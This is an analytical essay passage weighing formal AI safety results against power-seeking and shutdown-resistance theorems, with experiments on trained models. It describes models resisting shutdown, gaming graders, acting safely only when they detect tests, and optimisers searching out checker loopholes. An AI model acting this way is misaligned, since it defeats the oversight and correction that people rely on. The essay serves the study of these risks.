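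Suppose a model trains once on each of 1,000 different tasks. A habit that helps with only one task gets reinforced once, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can get reinforced 1,000 times. If the model instead trains on a single task 1,000 times, the specialised habit gets reinforced as often as the grader habit, and it ends up dominant if it was more common to begin with.

In the toy model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. The variety needed and the initial rarity form a roughly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed is multiplied by a roughly constant factor.

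If the toy model is right, the trend in AI development is unfavourable, because companies are training on more tasks at larger scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning campaign that generated over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, and the model's capabilities kept improving as the company added computing power. But the prediction about variety comes from theory. The o3 results don't test it separately, because they follow one run over time and don't compare narrow with varied training.

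Ordinary performance scores may not reveal that a model has learned a shortcut, such as behaving safely only in situations that look like tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in four controlled environments where models could learn such shortcuts. In some cases, the shortcut became more common while the model's score stayed the same or improved. Some shortcuts were also hard to remove.

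Models may also misjudge what a test is for. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it will score well by following every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of capabilities training, some models reasoned about tests so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. This makes the shutdown experiments harder to interpret, because a model that resists might think that getting round the shutdown is the puzzle, and a model that complies might only be giving the answer it expects the testers to want.

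### Which assumptions have failed?

The assumption that models learn the preferences their designers chose does not hold in general. The late version of o3 broke promises that its developers wanted it to keep, and changing its beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour. A weaker assumption, that training can make a chosen trait more common, has held up in several experiments. Quantitative results such as Nayebi's error bound could use this weaker assumption, but applying them requires knowing the worst-case size of the remaining error, which benchmark averages don't measure.

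None of these experiments directly tests the random draw. To do so, researchers would have to train many models in slightly different ways, identify their goals and see how those goals were distributed. The reward-seeking results suggest that some goals would turn up far more often than others. That would undermine the simple count, but the likely goals could still be unsafe.

The evidence on whether trained models resemble utility maximisers is indirect. A maximiser would resist a shutdown to finish a task, and would comply once its instructions ranked shutdown first. But a collection of context-dependent habits could produce the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test the same model's choices across many unrelated settings and see whether a single set of preferences explains them.

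The shutdown experiments show that an ambiguous request can be enough to make a model resist shutdown. They don't cover the harder cases in the theorems, such as a person who is mistaken, a switch that needs repair, or a successor that the model could build without a switch.

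## Do both kinds of result carry the same weight when judged by one standard?

Experiments on trained models don't confirm the bridging assumptions of either kind of theorem, so a fair comparison has to start with the theorems. The symmetry argument is strongest when the same mathematics supports both a safety result and a failure result. The clearest case is Dreamland, the network of harmless states that Thorstad uses in place of shutdown.

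### One theorem, two opposite answers

Turner and colleagues' original environment has two rooms and a shutdown state. Thorstad keeps the rooms, and each state in Dreamland stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has 20 states and the rooms have four in total. The agent can settle in any of the 24, each has a different reward, and only the long-run average reward matters to it. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, the highest one falls in Dreamland, making the best outcome harmless, in five cases out of six. If a single shutdown state replaced Dreamland, the best outcome would be harmless in only one case out of five.

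Thorstad therefore argues that either engineers have an easy remedy or counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad has some sympathy with defenders who say that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland similarly, but thinks this reply forces them to give up their argument.

A defender could object that the remedy wouldn't work outside the model. If counting sheep is a process on a computer, an agent that stays in the world can run it and do other things too. The world would then contain a copy of Dreamland, and the count would favour the world again.

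A better reply for the defender is to count kinds of outcome instead of the 24 states. Most goals concern some feature of the world, such as how much money the agent has, and don't give each state its own value. Suppose the agent cares only about what it is doing, and there is one activity in Dreamland and a different one in each of the four states outside. There are then five activities to rank, and the one in Dreamland comes first in only a fifth of the rankings.

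But this reply requires a decision about which differences the agent cares about, and the answer depends heavily on that decision:

| What the agent's goal distinguishes | Things to rank | Share of rankings that favour Dreamland |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | 24 | 5/6 |
| Activities | 5 | 1/5 |
| Only whether the agent is acting in the world | 2 | 1/2 |

The agent has the same options in every row. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, predicts that defenders of the theorem will lose most of its results if they start discussing how agents evaluate states. This prediction is too strong, since the same reasoning applies to kinds of outcome. But the size of the danger now depends on what we assume agents care about, and the theorem doesn't supply that assumption.

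### Strong conclusions need strong assumptions

Thorstad traces the problem to "designer neutrality", meaning that Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. It is hard to prove a substantive conclusion from so few assumptions. In one of Thorstad's examples, a person values helping an old lady cross the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping comes first in only a quarter of the ways to shuffle these numbers, and adding more crimes to the list would lower that share. That doesn't make the person likely to attack her, because upbringing and experience don't shuffle values at random.

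Gallow shows that random desires alone tell us little about what an agent will choose. In a one-off choice between n options, an agent with random desires picks each option with a probability of at least 1/2^(n − 1), provided its desires can depend on which option it takes. If an agent can shut down, carry on with its task or seize control, each option has a probability of at least 25%, so the probability of seizing control can't exceed 50%. The biases Gallow does find can be small. In an example with three options, the agent has a 38% probability of choosing the one that leaves least to chance and a 29% probability of choosing the one that leaves most.

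Theorems with more alarming conclusions need stronger assumptions. Thorstad describes an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between separate regions of the universe to maximise the sum of its utilities for all the regions. The agent loses nothing by draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. This model is directly about taking resources, whereas Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents will do so. But it implies a danger to people only if we assume that the agent's values give too little weight to the region where they live.

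Power-seeking theorems treat the designer's choices as if they made no difference, while most safety constructions assume that the designer has installed exactly the right property, such as a compensation term or a suitable prior. Real developers have partial control. In the experiments on training traits, they could make a trait more common but couldn't install it exactly.

Critics of the failure results also need substantive assumptions to conclude that advanced AI will be safe. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. Thorstad uses this to illustrate how well language models understand morality, and it is a fair example. But understanding morality differs from being motivated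 by it, as Thorstad's 2024 paper acknowledges. Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of shutdown resistance, and a single conversation is weaker evidence than a study.

### A checklist for both kinds of result

Six questions apply to theorems of either kind, except that the fifth is only relevant to safety results.

1. How strong is the quantifier? A result may cover every agent that meets its conditions, most agents of some kind, or only one.
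2. How realistic are the assumptions? Idealisation alone shouldn't disqualify a theorem. Tarsney points out that information is almost never free and no real game repeats forever, yet theorems about both are informative.
3. Do the formal terms mean what they ordinarily mean? Thorstad notes that, under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent could seek power by shutting itself down, if shutdown was what it valued most.
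4. Does the result survive small violations of its assumptions?
5. What is the safety cost?
6. Is there a way to get from the agent in the theorem to a system that someone could train?

| Result | Quantifier | Realism | Fit of terms | Small violations | Safety cost | Route through training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | All non-negative hidden costs | Need a base distribution that is already safe | Good: "hidden cost" covers any harm the utility function omits | Mostly tolerant: doubling the base risk at most doubles the bound | High for tasks that need unusual actions | Partial: best-of-N sampling comes close |
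| Indifference | All utility functions, given the compensation term | Needs access to the utility function and a clear signal | Narrow: no reason to repair the button or build obedient successors | Fragile: a small gain from tampering is enough | Low, apart from work that an update makes useless | Partial: Q-learning is safely interruptible, but Holtman's design needs an explicit planner |
| Off-switch game | All robots that face a rational person | Needs a well-informed person and a good prior | Good for one decision, weaker for longer games | Fragile when the robot is confident | The person's time | Partial: assistance games work at scale, but the experiment had no off switch |
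| Boxed myopic agent | Near-certain safety from some episode on, if the memory penalty is strong enough | Needs a sealed room and impossible computing power | Narrow: unambitious only about the outside world | Unknown: no figure for how strong the penalty must be | High for work that pays off in later episodes | None for the ideal agent |
| Power-seeking theorems | Most shuffled versions of any reward function | Need shuffled goals to be a guide to real ones | Loose: "power" is the ability to achieve goals, not control over people | Fragile: regrouping outcomes can reverse the count | Not applicable | Weak: a random draw stands in for training |
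| Thornley's theorems | All agents that meet the conditions | Need consistent preferences, and complete ones for some results | Good: the agent really does change the chance of a press | Mixed: a slight dislike of tampering may not help, but incomplete preferences might | Not applicable | None: the theorems take preferences as given |

Neither kind of result is consistently better, and the results differ about as much within each kind as between the two. Among the existence proofs, the quantilizer has a numerical bound and a rough counterpart in current practice, while nobody could run the ideal boxed agent or calculate when it would become safe. Among the proofs of failure, Thornley's conditions are explicit enough for an engineer to try to violate them one at a time, while the power-seeking count depends on how one divides up the outcomes.

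The loose meaning of "power" matters because the argument for catastrophe is about people losing it. Thorstad draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways this could happen. Machines could hold illegitimate power over people, people could lose the ability to build good lives, or people could lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The theorems don't establish that any of these is likely. Safety results have similar gaps, since an agent that is "indifferent" to its shutdown button may let the button break, which few people would call safe.

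Thorstad also objects that failure models describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for a basic reinforcement learning model to represent. The same objection applies to the boxed agent, because Cohen and colleagues expect it to become vastly superhuman while acting on a model in which the outside world may stand still until the door opens.

Adding one element to a model can change a result of either kind. Thorstad adds an earlier stage to Thornley's model, in which a person can ask the agent to shut down. The request may make the agent think that carrying on risks a catastrophe, or the agent may care about the person's wishes. It could then leave the button alone when it would otherwise have interfered. Thornley's theorem remains true, but one of its conditions may no longer hold, or the agent may no longer prefer to keep running. Garber and colleagues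 similarly changed the off-switch game by giving the robot private information, which made even an ideal assistant sometimes act without asking.

Both kinds of result are weakest in the last column. Turner and Tadepalli, who extended the power-seeking results to agents that don't choose optimally, speculate that changing the reward in training would change a system's internal goals, much as altering someone's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved. Inferring from the off-switch theorem that a trained assistant will defer also goes well beyond what was proved.

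Both sides sometimes rely on the same theorem, such as the one about free information. Tarsney uses it to argue that most agents will want information, a standard example of instrumental convergence. In their off-switch result, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use closely related reasoning to show that an uncertain robot will wait for a person's decision. Calling the reasoning realistic in one case and unrealistic in the other would be inconsistent. But the off-switch result needs an additional assumption, because a robot that waits also gives up the chance to overrule the person. A reader can therefore accept Tarsney's conclusion and doubt that the robot will defer without applying a double standard.

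### How can a theorem change anyone's mind?

A proof can reasonably change what people believe about AI, even though the theorem was already true, because nobody knows all the consequences of their own beliefs. Someone who hasn't multiplied 17 by 23 might think the answer is as likely to be above 390 as not. Once they work out that it is 391, they are certain.

Similarly, before anyone analysed the off-switch game, a reasonable person could have been unsure whether deference would follow from a few plausible assumptions or only from a long list of strange ones. The answer is evidence about how hard it is to design a safe agent. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely researchers were to find such a theorem if safe and useful designs are common than if they are rare.

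Two illustrations start from even odds on the claim "safe and useful designs are common". The probabilities are made up.

| Illustration | Chance of finding the theorem if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a theorem that researchers would probably find either way | 0.95 | 0.8 | About 54% |
| B: a theorem with mild assumptions and a low safety cost | 0.5 | 0.05 | About 91% |

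With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the claim as the chance of finding the theorem if the claim is true, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. In A, this is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.8), or about 0.54. In B, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

A theorem like A barely changes the odds because researchers can choose both the world and the agent. They can usually build a model in which some agent behaves well, even if safe and useful designs are rare, and another in which an agent behaves badly. If the probability of finding a failure theorem is 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.95 when it is false, that theorem alone lowers belief in the claim from 50% to about 46%. Someone who learns of both theorems should be back at 50%, assuming the discoveries are independent. By the symmetry argument, updating on only one of them is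 a mistake.

Four independent theorems as weak as A would together raise the belief to about 67%. But the four safety results in the checklist aren't independent, because they all model the machine as something that calculates expected utility or reward. If that is a poor model of trained systems, all four lose much of their relevance at once.

Theorem B is much stronger evidence because researchers would be unlikely to find it if safe and useful designs were rare. None of the four safety results is clearly like Theorem B, since each has either a demanding assumption or a serious drawback. Failing to find such a theorem is also evidence. If researchers had searched hard enough for B's probabilities to apply and found nothing, the belief should fall to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. It is difficult to judge whether they have searched that hard. The field is small, and Thornley's work on incomplete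 preferences is recent.

### Where does parity break down?

Parity supports asking the same questions of every theorem and discounting each one equally for the same fault. Anyone who dismisses the off-switch game because real people aren't perfectly rational should also discount Thornley's theorems if real machines don't have perfectly consistent preferences. But one may still deserve a larger discount overall.

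Giving two results equal weight is easiest to defend when they have the same form. Few pairs match as closely as Dreamland and the original power-seeking result, which both cover most reward assignments, use nearly the same environment and treat shuffled goals in the same way. They are therefore equally credible as predictions about real systems.

A "for most" claim and a "there exists" claim can both be true. Suppose there are a million possible goals, and all but 1,000 would lead an agent to resist shutdown. A developer who picks a goal at random has a 0.1% chance of getting a safe one, but the chance is close to 100% if the developer can identify one of the 1,000 and install it reliably. If the installation works 70% of the time and otherwise produces a random goal, the chance is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.001, or just over 70%. Almost all of that figure comes from the developer's success rate, which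 neither the number of safe goals nor the existence proof helps to estimate.

Some safety results are also worst-case guarantees, so showing that most utility functions are dangerous doesn't refute the quantilizer bound. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million disaster, the limit of one in ten thousand holds even if 99% of utility functions, including the quantilizer's own, would lead a maximiser to cause the disaster. For a single choice, the bound should therefore outweigh the count of dangerous utility functions, but only for someone who trusts the base distribution, because the guarantee depends on it.

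## Are there good reasons to weigh the two kinds of result differently?

The case for giving failure results more weight begins with the fact that most safety results, like the quantilizer bound, have at least one assumption that must hold in every situation the system will meet.

### One failure is enough

A single disastrous situation is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe means covering every situation. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, defines safety so that one violation on any input makes a program unsafe. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, holds that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

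Suppose a system will face 1,000 unfamiliar situations. If a safety theorem's assumptions have a 99.9% chance of holding in each one, independently, the chance that they hold in all of them is 37%. If a failure theorem's assumptions have a 0.1% chance of holding in each, the chance that they hold at least once is 63%. A failure theorem can therefore be a good reason to worry even if its assumptions are usually false.

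But real situations aren't independent. Whether a machine has a good prior, for example, is mostly settled before it meets any of them, so a theorem that assumes a good prior could have a 99.9% chance of applying to all 1,000. A broken assumption also needn't cause a disaster, and engineers don't ask for perfection. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a nuclear plant always has some risk of a radiological spill, and that regulators, users and developers have to decide how much of this "residual risk" to tolerate. The argument is a good reason to discount theorems that fail if an assumption is even slightly violated, such as those about indifference, but a weaker reason to discount the quantilizer bound, which gets worse only gradually as the base distribution does.

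### Optimisers look for the gaps

Engineers can often tolerate a flaw that would rarely cause problems by chance, but not if the system itself is searching for it. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but gets a perfect score from an automatic checker. Someone who submits 100 random plans has about a 0.01% chance of including one. An agent that searches ten million random plans for the best score is almost certain to find one.

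Holtman chose a balancing term over penalties for manipulation partly because an agent that could gain unlimited reward by manipulating people would be "very motivated to find and exploit loopholes" in the penalties. Failure theorems don't have this weakness, since most of them assume a capable optimiser and so become more relevant as agents get better at searching.

The best reply is that an agent exploits a mistake only if doing so gets it something it wants. Someone who wants a friend to be happy has no reason to trick the friend into reporting happiness. An agent that wants a high score will look for the checker's mistakes, but one that wants what the checker was supposed to measure will try to avoid them. Designers can also limit how hard an agent searches, as quantilizers and KL penalties do. However, the argument about motives depends on giving the agent the intended motive, and the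 experiments on o3 suggest that training can strengthen the motive to please the grader instead.

### What if other developers choose something else?

A safe design doesn't help much if somebody else builds a dangerous one. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster, observes that a sponge is very safe, but that building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* makes the related point that not building superintelligent agents works only if nobody ever builds them, and that otherwise people will have to deal with the problem later.

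If each of Yudkowsky's six developers independently has a 90% chance of adopting a safe design, the chance that all six do is only 53%. On this view, a safety result has to persuade every developer, because a demonstrated failure only has to happen once in practice.

However, developers copy each other, and a government can require all of them to use the same safeguard. If the safe design performs as well as the alternatives, hardly anyone has a reason to refuse it. The argument also assumes that one dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe even if the other five developers have safe systems that could help to contain it, and none of the failure theorems proves that. Competition would be just as much of a problem for a design that had passed every practical test, so it is a reason to doubt that safe AI will prevail, whatever the evidence that a particular design is safe.

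### The two mistakes don't cost the same

People who wrongly distrust a safe system lose its benefits, but they may not survive wrongly trusting a dangerous one. According to MIRI's list, this difference accounts for most of the danger. Developers can learn from the mistakes of weak systems, but if a powerful enough system goes wrong, nobody will be left to try again.

Suppose deploying a safe system has a value of 1 and deploying an unsafe one has a value of −1,000. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the chance that the system is safe exceeds about 99.9%. A safety theorem that multiplied the odds of safety by ten could raise this chance from 50% to 91%, and the developer still shouldn't deploy. If an equally strong failure theorem divided the odds by ten, it could lower the chance from 99.95% to 99.5%, and the developer should then cancel the deployment.

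Both theorems in this example carry the same weight as evidence. How harmful a mistake would be determines how sure the developer has to be, and the developer's initial confidence determines which theorem changes the decision. If the developer had started at 99.5%, the safety theorem would have changed it instead.

Some possible harms are also so severe that including them in a risk calculation no longer helps to compare designs. Feakins and colleagues note that if the severity of an existential catastrophe is infinite, even a negligible chance of one seems to make the risk infinite. A design with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction would then be no better than one with a 50% chance. UK safety regulation handles such cases by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a developer has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further improvement is grossly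 disproportionate to the benefit. When the possible harm is extinction, even very expensive precautions could be proportionate.

### Who has to make the case?

In many dangerous industries, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to run the system. They have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A nuclear regulator, for example, doesn't have to prove that a reactor will fail before refusing to let it start. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including the car industry and healthcare, have since adopted them.

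Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for arguing that a system is safe because their tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights that don't crash are only part of the evidence. A safety theorem could support the kind of design argument they want. But they doubt that formal methods will work for general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for more modest software.

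A burden of proof determines which side must persuade and what happens if it fails, but not how much each piece of evidence counts. A court that presumes a defendant innocent can still judge the witnesses on both sides by the same standards.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, show what this could look like for AI. Their method is to check whether each simplification in an argument is "true enough" for the decision at hand. They tried it on a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and sketched how it would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's argument relies more on theory and indirect evidence because it concerns a whole category of future systems, but the method still helped the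 researchers find its less justified steps.

### Can one workable design be enough?

If designers can choose what to build, a single workable design may matter more than any number of bad ones. Most ways of bolting metal together don't produce an aeroplane, but aircraft designers don't bolt metal together at random. In an earlier work that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky argued against the claim that friendly AI is impossible, writing that "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier".

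Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, offer a family of counterexamples. They show that although no program can check every possible AI, one can build an endless list of aligned AIs from parts already proved safe. In one construction, a "judge" program checks each output before anyone receives it. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with a default answer that the judge accepts. This works with any AI that is guaranteed to finish its computation, although the default answers may make it less useful. Melo and colleagues admit that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. Their proof assumes the judge is correct, so it moves the problem of human values into the judge without solving it.

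Finding a design that looks workable is also easier than knowing that it will work where it matters. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post about correcting AI systems through repeated testing, compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builder can easily fix leaks and drag, but the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the lake tests stop revealing faults, the builder can make progress only by understanding how the ocean differs from the lake. The post argues that AI developers lack this understanding. When they train away a visible fault, they often can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test.

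One commenter asked whether an AI that was starting to go wrong might notice and warn its developers. The author agreed this could sometimes happen, but expected many of the changes to be too fast or messy to catch. The ship analogy is a strong objection to relying on tests, but theorems can supply some of the missing understanding. The post objects to approaches that depend on repeated fixes, not to those that start from a theoretical account of why a system accepts correction.

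### Assumptions as a specification

A false assumption may make a prediction worthless, but a builder can try to make the assumption true. For example, if a theorem assumes that nobody can damage the agent's computer, engineers can protect the computer.

Suppliers in other industries already state the conditions under which their products are safe. A company that sells a railway signalling component, for example, lists conditions that the buyer has to meet. Barrett and colleagues' fictional company had no such list when it tried to rely on a safety case from Google DeepMind, which argued that DeepMind's models couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. The safety case assumed that Google's staff and systems would oversee the model, but customers don't get this oversight with the model. It also covered only severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues take to mean more than $1 billion, while the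 fictional company wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. So the company had to design its own controls.

Designers can use failure theorems as specifications too, by avoiding what the theorems assume. Thornley's work on incomplete preferences started this way. Safety theorems still have an advantage, because satisfying all of a safety theorem's assumptions guarantees the behaviour it describes, whereas breaking one assumption of a failure theorem only removes one reason to expect trouble.

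Holtman describes two ways to close the gap between a theorem's model and reality. The first is to move the model closer to reality, as Holtman did by replacing an agent that knows everything about its world with one that learns and has limited memory. The second is to move reality closer to the model, which Holtman illustrates with a bridge.

An engineer draws the bridge on a computer and simulates it under many combinations of weather, earthquakes and traffic. The simulated force on every steel beam must stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, such as 3. A beam that would fail at 300 units of force, for example, can bear no more than 100 in any simulation. The extra strength makes the real bridge more likely to keep the shape it has in the drawing, which makes the simulation more likely to stay accurate.

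The factor of 3 has to cover several kinds of uncertainty. Steel varies in strength, but the manufacturer usually has good figures for that. Past records help predict storms and traffic, though they help less with rare extremes. Wind and traffic can also set the bridge swinging in ways that are very hard to predict. Where calculation is not enough, engineers depend on what Holtman calls a safety culture, the shared written and unwritten rules about which tests to run and when expert judgement will do. These rules reflect values as well as facts, since car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft engineers do.

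Holtman's theorems have one advantage over the bridge simulation, which is that they don't depend on estimates of the weather, because they hold in every environment the model can describe. But Holtman expects feedback to be even less predictable in learning systems that interact with people than in bridges. An agent might also search for the weakest point in a design, which traffic on a bridge doesn't do.

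An agent can still have something like a safety factor. Holtman caps the reward an agent can get from its production sensor and sets the penalty for breaking into its own computer high enough to cancel any gain. Suppose the cap is 20 points per step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent can expect at most 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 points in total, so a penalty of 200 is enough if the agent puts its chance of being caught at 100%. A penalty of 600 is enough if it puts that chance at one in three or higher.

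However, the agent in Holtman's polka-dot example estimated its chance of being caught at 0.027% per step. To deter it from even a one-step visit, the penalty would have to be about 740,000, and penalties that large distort the rest of its behaviour. Holtman also suggests a decoy button, protected by the same kind of sensors, that promises a bigger reward but shuts the agent down. If the agent found a way past the sensors, it would go for the decoy first. So engineers can build in margins against an agent's mistakes, but no single margin covers every mistake it could make.

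### Should a proof of solvability come first?

Yampolskiy thinks researchers should have first established whether people can control advanced AI. Computer scientists normally show that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, but in 2020 he knew of no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that such control was possible in principle.

An existence proof would partly meet this demand. It would show that control is possible for a particular kind of machine in a particular kind of world, so work on that version of the problem isn't doomed from the start. It wouldn't show that anyone can build the machine, or build it in time. Yampolskiy also has in mind a harder version, in which people must stay safely in control of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and 99% safety isn't enough. No bridge would meet that standard, and all existing safety results fall far short of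 it.

The demand is also hard to follow consistently, because looking for a proof of solvability is itself an investment in the problem. Yampolskiy writes that nobody knows "with any degree of confidence" whether the control problem is solvable. That uncertainty is as good a reason to look for safe designs as to look for a proof that none exist.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no proof could provide the guarantee people want. We can verify a fixed system at one moment, but no algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. Adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need supervising too. The argument is partly a reply to Melo and colleagues, whose guarantee covers systems that always finish computing.

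Like Nayebi's theorem about safety checkers, this result doesn't rule out verifying a particular system. For example, a developer could let an AI rewrite everything except Melo and colleagues' judge and the mechanism that enforces its decisions, so that every later version's outputs would still need the same judge's approval. Gumbau Mezquita treats restrictions like this as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. That seems fair, but it replaces an impossibility with the question of how much of each a system can lose and still be useful.

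### Which claim is at stake?

Safety results matter more than failure results for testing the claim that unsafe behaviour is inevitable, because one suitable example of safe behaviour would refute it. The unverifiability theorems don't establish that unsafe behaviour is inevitable, since Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system can be safe even if no proof of its safety exists.

But refuting inevitability wouldn't answer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist. MIRI's list states that the problems it describes are solvable in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for a proof of safety, and would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The disagreement is about whether developers will find a design that works before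 they run out of chances, and an existence proof helps only if it brings them closer to such a design.

Failure results are more relevant than safety results to the default claim, which concerns what happens when nobody takes special precautions. A design that needs a sealed room or a carefully calculated compensation term is hardly evidence about that. The optimisation argument is also strongest here, since careless developers will leave more gaps for an agent to find. Failure theorems are still limited evidence for the default claim, and experiments on trained models show more directly what training produces. A safety result would matter more to this claim if it covered something developers already do, as the results on KL penalties partly do.

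Neither kind of result generally deserves more weight in judging the claim that somebody will build a safe and useful system. A safety theorem would be most valuable if it showed that a system could be made safe with little loss of usefulness, under assumptions that engineers could satisfy with a margin for error. A failure theorem would be most valuable if it ruled out a whole family of designs that developers were about to try. Competition matters most for this claim, because most people might use other systems even if a safe one exists.

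A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Both kinds of theorem help with the first question but hardly help with the other two.

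## Why do critics and proponents apply different standards in practice?

People don't always have a good reason for weighing the two kinds of result differently. Some make what the blogger Scott Alexander called an "isolated demand for rigour", holding one claim to a strict standard while letting similar claims pass. It's hard to tell from a verdict alone whether someone is doing this, but a few researchers have argued about particular proofs in public, and one of them later changed his mind.

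### Two objections to an abstract

Holtman wrote on an AI safety forum that some designs provably meet more of the requirements for corrigibility than the 2015 attempts did, and linked to his first paper on the subject. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't looked at it yet but "would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims made in the abstract". Turner, who had read about six pages, agreed that the claims were very large.

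Holtman answered that both were objecting to what they expected such a paper to contain. He suspected them of "utopian" hopes for mathematics that would make AI perfectly safe in all circumstances. Every real proof has conditions, so it will disappoint anyone with such hopes. His abstract limited the result to "a large set of non-hostile universes".

But Holtman also promised in the abstract to add corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents, and Turner read this as a claim about how real systems would behave in use. Turner complained that Holtman called an agent corrigible when he had only shown that it satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Turner avoids this problem in his own work by writing "POWER" for the quantity in his theorems and "power" for the everyday idea. Holtman replied that mathematicians often use a word in both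 senses, and that he had taken five of his six formal properties from the paper that introduced the term.

Turner's complaint is fair, but it also applies to the title of his own best-known paper. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" doesn't put "power" in capitals to mark it as a technical term. A reader who sees only the title could easily think the theorem is about power over people, so the paper needs the same warning as the one he criticises.

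### A rock on the button

Turner also had a more technical objection, which was that a trained agent learns its own picture of the world and Turner didn't think anyone knew how to reliably pick out a particular event in it. An agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its button, for example, may be unable to tell whether people are pressing the button or a rock has fallen on it.

Holtman said that his agent doesn't have to tell whether a person or a rock pressed the button, because it stops whenever the signal arrives. He would rather have a stray rock stop the agent now and then than trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in every emergency. This is a good answer to the problem of stray rocks, but it doesn't help if something has cut the wire before a person presses the button.

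Holtman added that designers can make a learned model of the world very reliable by testing the agent and then keeping it in the conditions they tested. Turner doubted that people would survive testing a sufficiently advanced system, and asked whether keeping its conditions fixed would mean "pausing the world forever". Holtman gave the example of an AI that runs a paperclip factory. Engineers can keep it inside with physical barriers and overseers who aren't afraid to use a kill switch, and they can keep radically new technology out. He accepted that these measures would sometimes fail, since he aimed to lower the risk and didn't think anyone could eliminate it.

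Turner was right to ask more of Holtman's proof on this point than of his own theorems. In the power-seeking theorems, only the researcher needs to know which state represents shutdown, because the agent avoids that state by preferring something else. Holtman's agent is safe only if it responds to the right signal, so engineers have to connect the button in the model to a real one.

In a later discussion, Holtman wrote that the 2015 paper on corrigibility had "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". He was right that one group's failed construction is weak evidence of difficulty, especially when later work repairs some of its faults. But "myth" is too strong, since Holtman himself found situations where his improved agent would still lobby against an update.

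Holtman's correspondent had a different doubt. To achieve something no human can do yet, an AI would have to search for actions that lead to the result, and the correspondent argued that the existing proofs might cover only agents too limited to do that. Holtman largely agreed that search is needed. His agents do search through plans, although they plan as if nobody will ever change their goals. The objection therefore doesn't refute his theorem, but it raises the question of whether a system trained to make new discoveries would keep planning that way when a more realistic plan would better achieve its goals.

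### Turner turns on his own theorems

Turner has been just as hard on his own results, starting with a safety result, attainable utility preservation, which is a method of limiting side effects. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he said he expected people to turn one of the method's settings too far. He also said that it didn't address whether a trained system would adopt the goal its designers intended, and that he had come to think maximising an objective was the wrong starting point for producing the properties people want from advanced AI.

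Two years later, in May 2023, he criticised a failure result. He added a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of the power-seeking theorems, which use step-by-step models called Markov decision processes (MDPs). In it, he called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected the post to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't first understood what was wrong with it.

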